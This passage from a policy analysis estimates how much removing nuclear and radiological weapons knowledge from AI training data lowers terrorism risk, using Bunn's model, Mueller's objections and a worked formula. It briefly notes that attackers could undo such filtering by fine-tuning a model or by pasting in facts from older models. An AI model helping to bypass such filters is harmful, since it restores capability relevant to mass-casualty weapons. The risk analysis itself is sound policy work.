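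Developers also can't control what others publish. Researchers measure uplift against publicly available tools, which include every open-weight model already released. Once one capable model with good nuclear knowledge is available, filtering the next one achieves much less. A user could even paste facts from the old model into the new one. Anthropic similarly argues in its scaling policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers and that those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

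This is a good argument for common standards, but it doesn't justify doing nothing without them. Newer models reason better than older ones, and knowledge retrieved from an old model is less useful than knowledge a strong model can draw on directly. Filtering a leading model can therefore still deprive an attacker of some useful capability, though less than if every developer filtered theirs.

AI companies show little sign of a common standard so far. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed only one human uplift trial, by Anthropic, which concerned biological weapons and had eight to ten people in each group. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI, all of which had published the weights of capable models. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had filtered some CBRN text from the training data of its open-weight model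 gpt-oss, but the study by Wallace and colleagues found a filter in that model ineffective.

Companies with closed models disclose little more about their training data. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says it cleans its training data with methods including "deduplication and classification", but its description of the process does not mention weapons.

Open weights make it easier to test a model without the developer's co-operation. The NNSA could download a published model, run it in a secure environment without refusals or classifiers, and find out what information about weapon design it contains. But by then the model would already be public. To be useful to the developer, the test would have to come before release, as it does under the new cyber scheme, and the NNSA would have to be willing to say at least whether the model had passed.

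## A worked estimate of the risk that removal could take away

The safety a developer gains by removing weapons knowledge from its model depends on how often attackers use the model, how much it helps them, and how much of that help they would lose after the removal. Nobody knows these quantities well, but simple arithmetic shows how they combine and which matter most.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

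For nuclear weapons, the estimate can start from a published model. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) divides an attack into stages: a group tries to get a weapon or fissile material, turns what it gets into a working explosive, and delivers it. In Bunn's numerical example, there are two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance a year of making a serious attempt, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt takes one of four routes.

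| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives a 0.20 chance that an attempt obtains the material. Bunn put the chance of then making a working weapon at 0.4, and of delivering and detonating it at 0.7, so the chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is

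$$0.20 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.056$$

At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of at least one attack in a year is $1 - (1 - 0.056)^{0.6}$, or about 3.4 per cent, which compounds to about 29 per cent over ten years. Bunn valued the harm at $4 trillion, including part of the economic and political aftermath, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion a decade.

Bunn calls these values one plausible estimate and invites readers to substitute their own. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation detailed and plausible, but the evidence for some of the values is thin. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point out that the black-market figures are based on two groups, al Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which managed to buy any material. There has been no nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years since Bunn's article, but his numbers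 imply about even odds of no attack over that period, so this is only slight evidence against his estimate.

### Mueller's objection

Mueller (2010) thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism is vanishingly small. In *Atomic Obsession*, he lists 20 tasks, all of which a group would have to complete in what he considers the most likely scenario, from finding a badly guarded source of uranium to setting off the device. He argues that a long series of tasks can be very close to impossible even if each one is "not impossible", as people who warn about nuclear terrorism tend to say.

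A group with an even chance of success at each of twenty tasks would have about one chance in a million of completing them all. If the chance at each task were one in three, the overall chance would be one in 3.5 billion, which is probably the source of the one-in-three-billion estimate that Downes and Hobbs attribute to him. To reach Bunn's 0.056, a group would have to succeed at each task about 87 per cent of the time.

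Multiplying in this way exaggerates the difficulty if every task gets the same low odds. A group that has managed the first ten tasks is presumably competent, well funded and good at keeping secrets, so its chances at the next ten should be better than a typical group's. The number of tasks is also partly arbitrary. Mueller says he could have listed more, and splitting one task into two lowers the product if each half gets the same odds as the whole, even though the work is no harder.

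Still, Bunn may have left too much out. For their nuclear benchmark, Gupta and colleagues used a dataset of 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and in 19 of them the authorities got the material back. If thieves keep the material only four times in 23, adding that step to Bunn's model cuts the ten-year risk from 29 per cent to under 6. (This may go too far, since Bunn's 0.4 could already allow for some recoveries, and the dataset cannot include thefts that nobody noticed.)

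Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can meaningfully put a number on the risk. By their count, published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They take the highest estimate, a probability of more than one in two each year, from a 2004 book by Graham Allison, but the forecast that Mueller quotes from that book covers a decade, which works out at about 7 per cent a year. Using that figure reduces the range to about eight orders of magnitude, which hardly weakens their point. They would rather use risk models to find out where analysts disagree. Most of the disputed numbers do not affect the proportion of the risk that removal takes away.

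### The formula, with two examples

Let $p_0$ be the chance that attackers without the model succeed at the step where knowledge limits them, and $p_1$ the chance with it. If a share $s$ of attempts use the model, the average chance of success at that step is

$$(1-s)\,p_0 + s\,p_1 = p_0 + s\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

If removal undoes a share $e$ of the uplift, this average falls by $e\,s\,(p_1-p_0)$. In Bunn's model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is proportional to the chance at each stage, so the whole risk per attempt falls by the same proportion:

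$$\text{share of risk removed} = \frac{e\,s\,(p_1-p_0)}{p_0 + s\,(p_1-p_0)}$$

The two examples below rest on assumptions.

| | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $s$ | Perfect removal ($e=1$) | Partial removal ($e=0.33$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Radiological | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 21% | 7% |

In the nuclear example, $p_0$ is Bunn's estimate of the chance of making a working weapon, and the four points of uplift are a guess because no published experiment has tested that step. In the radiological example, $p_1$ is the average chance of delivery that experts gave to model-assisted plans in Amazon's study. That rating covers the whole plan rather than one step. Gupta and colleagues give no matching figure for plans made with a search engine alone, so 0.15 is also a guess, as is the assumption that half of all attempts use the model.

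The value of 0.33 for $e$ comes from the filter that Chen and colleagues tested, although their test questions did not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. A model that loses a third of its advantage on a multiple-choice test may lose more or less than a third of its usefulness to an attacker. Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the lost capability an attacker could restore by training the model further or by supplying text in the prompt. If an attacker restored some of it, $e$ would be lower.

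### Why the material barrier drops out

The chance of getting material does not appear in the formula because it multiplies the risk both before and after removal, and so cancels. If that chance were 0.02 instead of Bunn's 0.20, the risk would fall to about a tenth of his figure, but perfect removal would still take away 4.8 per cent of it. The premise that material is the main barrier is therefore a good reason to think nuclear terrorism unlikely, but not to think that removal takes away a smaller proportion of the risk.

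(The proportion applies strictly to the expected number of attacks. When the risk is high, the chance of at least one attack falls by a little less. With the model's help added to Bunn's other values, the ten-year risk is 30.5 per cent, and perfect removal brings it back to 29.2, a reduction of 4.1 per cent.)

The chance of getting the material no longer cancels out of the estimate if the model also helps people get it. Suppose the model raises that chance from 0.20 to 0.22 for those who use it, as well as raising their chance of making a weapon from 0.40 to 0.44. Removing both kinds of help would then cut the risk by 9.5 per cent, about twice as much as before. A filter aimed only at weapon design would cut it by about 5 per cent, because the advice on theft and smuggling would still be in the model. Amazon's study tested plans for acquiring and moving material and found no meaningful uplift,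 which is some reason to leave this effect out for now. However, Gupta and colleagues also recommend finding out why the model helped people reach expert-level nuclear plans in a calibration test, so the question is still open.

Bunn's model also allows a comparison with guarding the material better. He supposes that security upgrades halve the success rate of thefts and cut that of black-market purchases by 40 per cent, and that groups then make a fifth fewer attempts. The ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 per cent. That is a gain of about 15 percentage points, against just over one point for perfect removal in the nuclear example. (Another of Bunn's comparisons is less reliable. He calculates that a moderately successful counterterrorism programme would cut the risk to 9.4 per cent, but he applies the improvement to the yearly risk of 3.4 per cent when he should apply it to the 5.6 per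 cent chance per attempt. The corrected figure is about 15 per cent.)

### Which input matters most

It helps to rewrite the formula with the relative uplift $r = (p_1 - p_0)/p_0$, which is 10 per cent in the nuclear example and 53 per cent in the radiological one:

$$\text{share of risk removed} = \frac{e\,s\,r}{1 + s\,r}$$

When $s\,r$ is small, doubling any of the three inputs roughly doubles the result. But $e$ and $s$ cannot exceed 1, and even if every attacker in the nuclear example used the model and removal were perfect, the reduction would be only 9.1 per cent. Relative uplift, $r$, is not capped at 1. If the model raised the chance of making a weapon from 0.40 to 0.60, the reduction from perfect removal would be 20 per cent, even if only half of attackers used the model.

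Relative uplift is also the input that the evidence constrains least, and it depends heavily on how well attackers would do without the model. In the next table, only $p_0$ changes, while $p_1$ stays at 0.23 and $s$ at 0.5, as in the radiological example.

| Chance without the model ($p_0$) | Perfect removal | Partial removal ($e=0.33$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 53% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 21% | 7% |
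| 0.20 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.23 | 0% | 0% |

The top row uses the rate at which past radiological plots led to a release, and the bottom row is for the case where a search engine does just as well as the model. Amazon presumably has the ratings for the plans that people wrote with only a search engine. Publishing the average of those ratings would narrow this range more than any further argument about the other inputs.

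Someone who agrees with Mueller might object that Bunn's 0.40 is far too high for a group building its first weapon. If the true chance is 0.05 and the model still adds four percentage points, perfect removal takes away 29 per cent of a much smaller risk. But a model seems unlikely to add as many points for a group that was nearly certain to fail as for one with a reasonable chance. If it instead raises every group's chance by a tenth of its original value, perfect removal still takes away 4.8 per cent of the risk.

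### What a small share of a large harm is worth

A reduction of 1.6 per cent is small, but it applies to an event whose cost Bunn puts at $4 trillion. The table keeps the percentages from the nuclear example and varies the size of the risk.

| Chance of an attack in ten years | Expected loss | Saved by perfect removal | Saved by partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5% (Bunn's values plus the model's help) | $1.2 trillion | $50 billion | $16 billion |
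| 1% | $40 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1 in 580 million (20 tasks at one in three, six attempts) | $6,900 | $330 | $110 |

Some of the more sceptical analysts gave a figure of one per cent when Bunn was writing. At that level, a filter that undid only a third of a small uplift would be worth about $60 million a year to the world, if the other assumptions hold. It would be worth about $11 a year on the harshest version of Mueller's arithmetic. Downes and Hobbs' objection is strongest here, because the dollar value depends on the number that they say nobody can estimate.

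Bunn's $4 trillion estimate of the harm is also uncertain. He admits that many of the consequences are hard to price, and Mueller argues that people habitually exaggerate what a single bomb would do. But an error in the harm by a factor of two or three matters little compared with an error in the probability by a factor of a thousand or a million.

Removal may save less money in the radiological example than in the nuclear one, even though it reduces the risk by a larger percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that a radiological attack would cost $10 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years. The expected loss is $1 billion, of which perfect removal would save about $210 million and partial removal about $70 million. Each is about a ninth of the corresponding saving from nuclear removal at a 1 per cent risk. A radiological attack would have to be much more likely,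 or much more expensive, for the savings to be equal.

### When attackers can get the same help elsewhere

So far the arithmetic assumes that attackers who lose the model's help find no substitute. If other models or documents replace a share $k$ of that help, $e$ becomes $e\,(1-k)$, and removal doesn't reduce the risk at all if they replace all of it. With $k = 0.8$, perfect removal takes away about 1 per cent of the nuclear risk and 4 per cent of the radiological risk, and partial removal takes away 0.3 and 1.4 per cent.

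Web search is easy to count twice. The chance without the model, $p_0$, already includes the help of an ordinary search engine, so $k$ should include only the extra help that a filtered model gives by finding and explaining web pages. Other AI models can also be counted twice. Amazon compared its model with a search engine, so a rival model with the same knowledge counts as a substitute in $k$. If a study gave the comparison group the rival model from the start, $p_0$ would be higher and the uplift smaller, and counting the rival again in $k$ would understate what removal achieves.

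The same reasoning applies to a single company's market share. If half of all attempts use some model, but only one in ten uses this company's, its filter can affect only a fifth of the uplift, and the reductions again fall to about 1 and 4 per cent. They fall further if those users can switch to another model. When several developers remove the same knowledge, their filters cover more of the attempts and $k$ falls, so each filter achieves more than it would alone.
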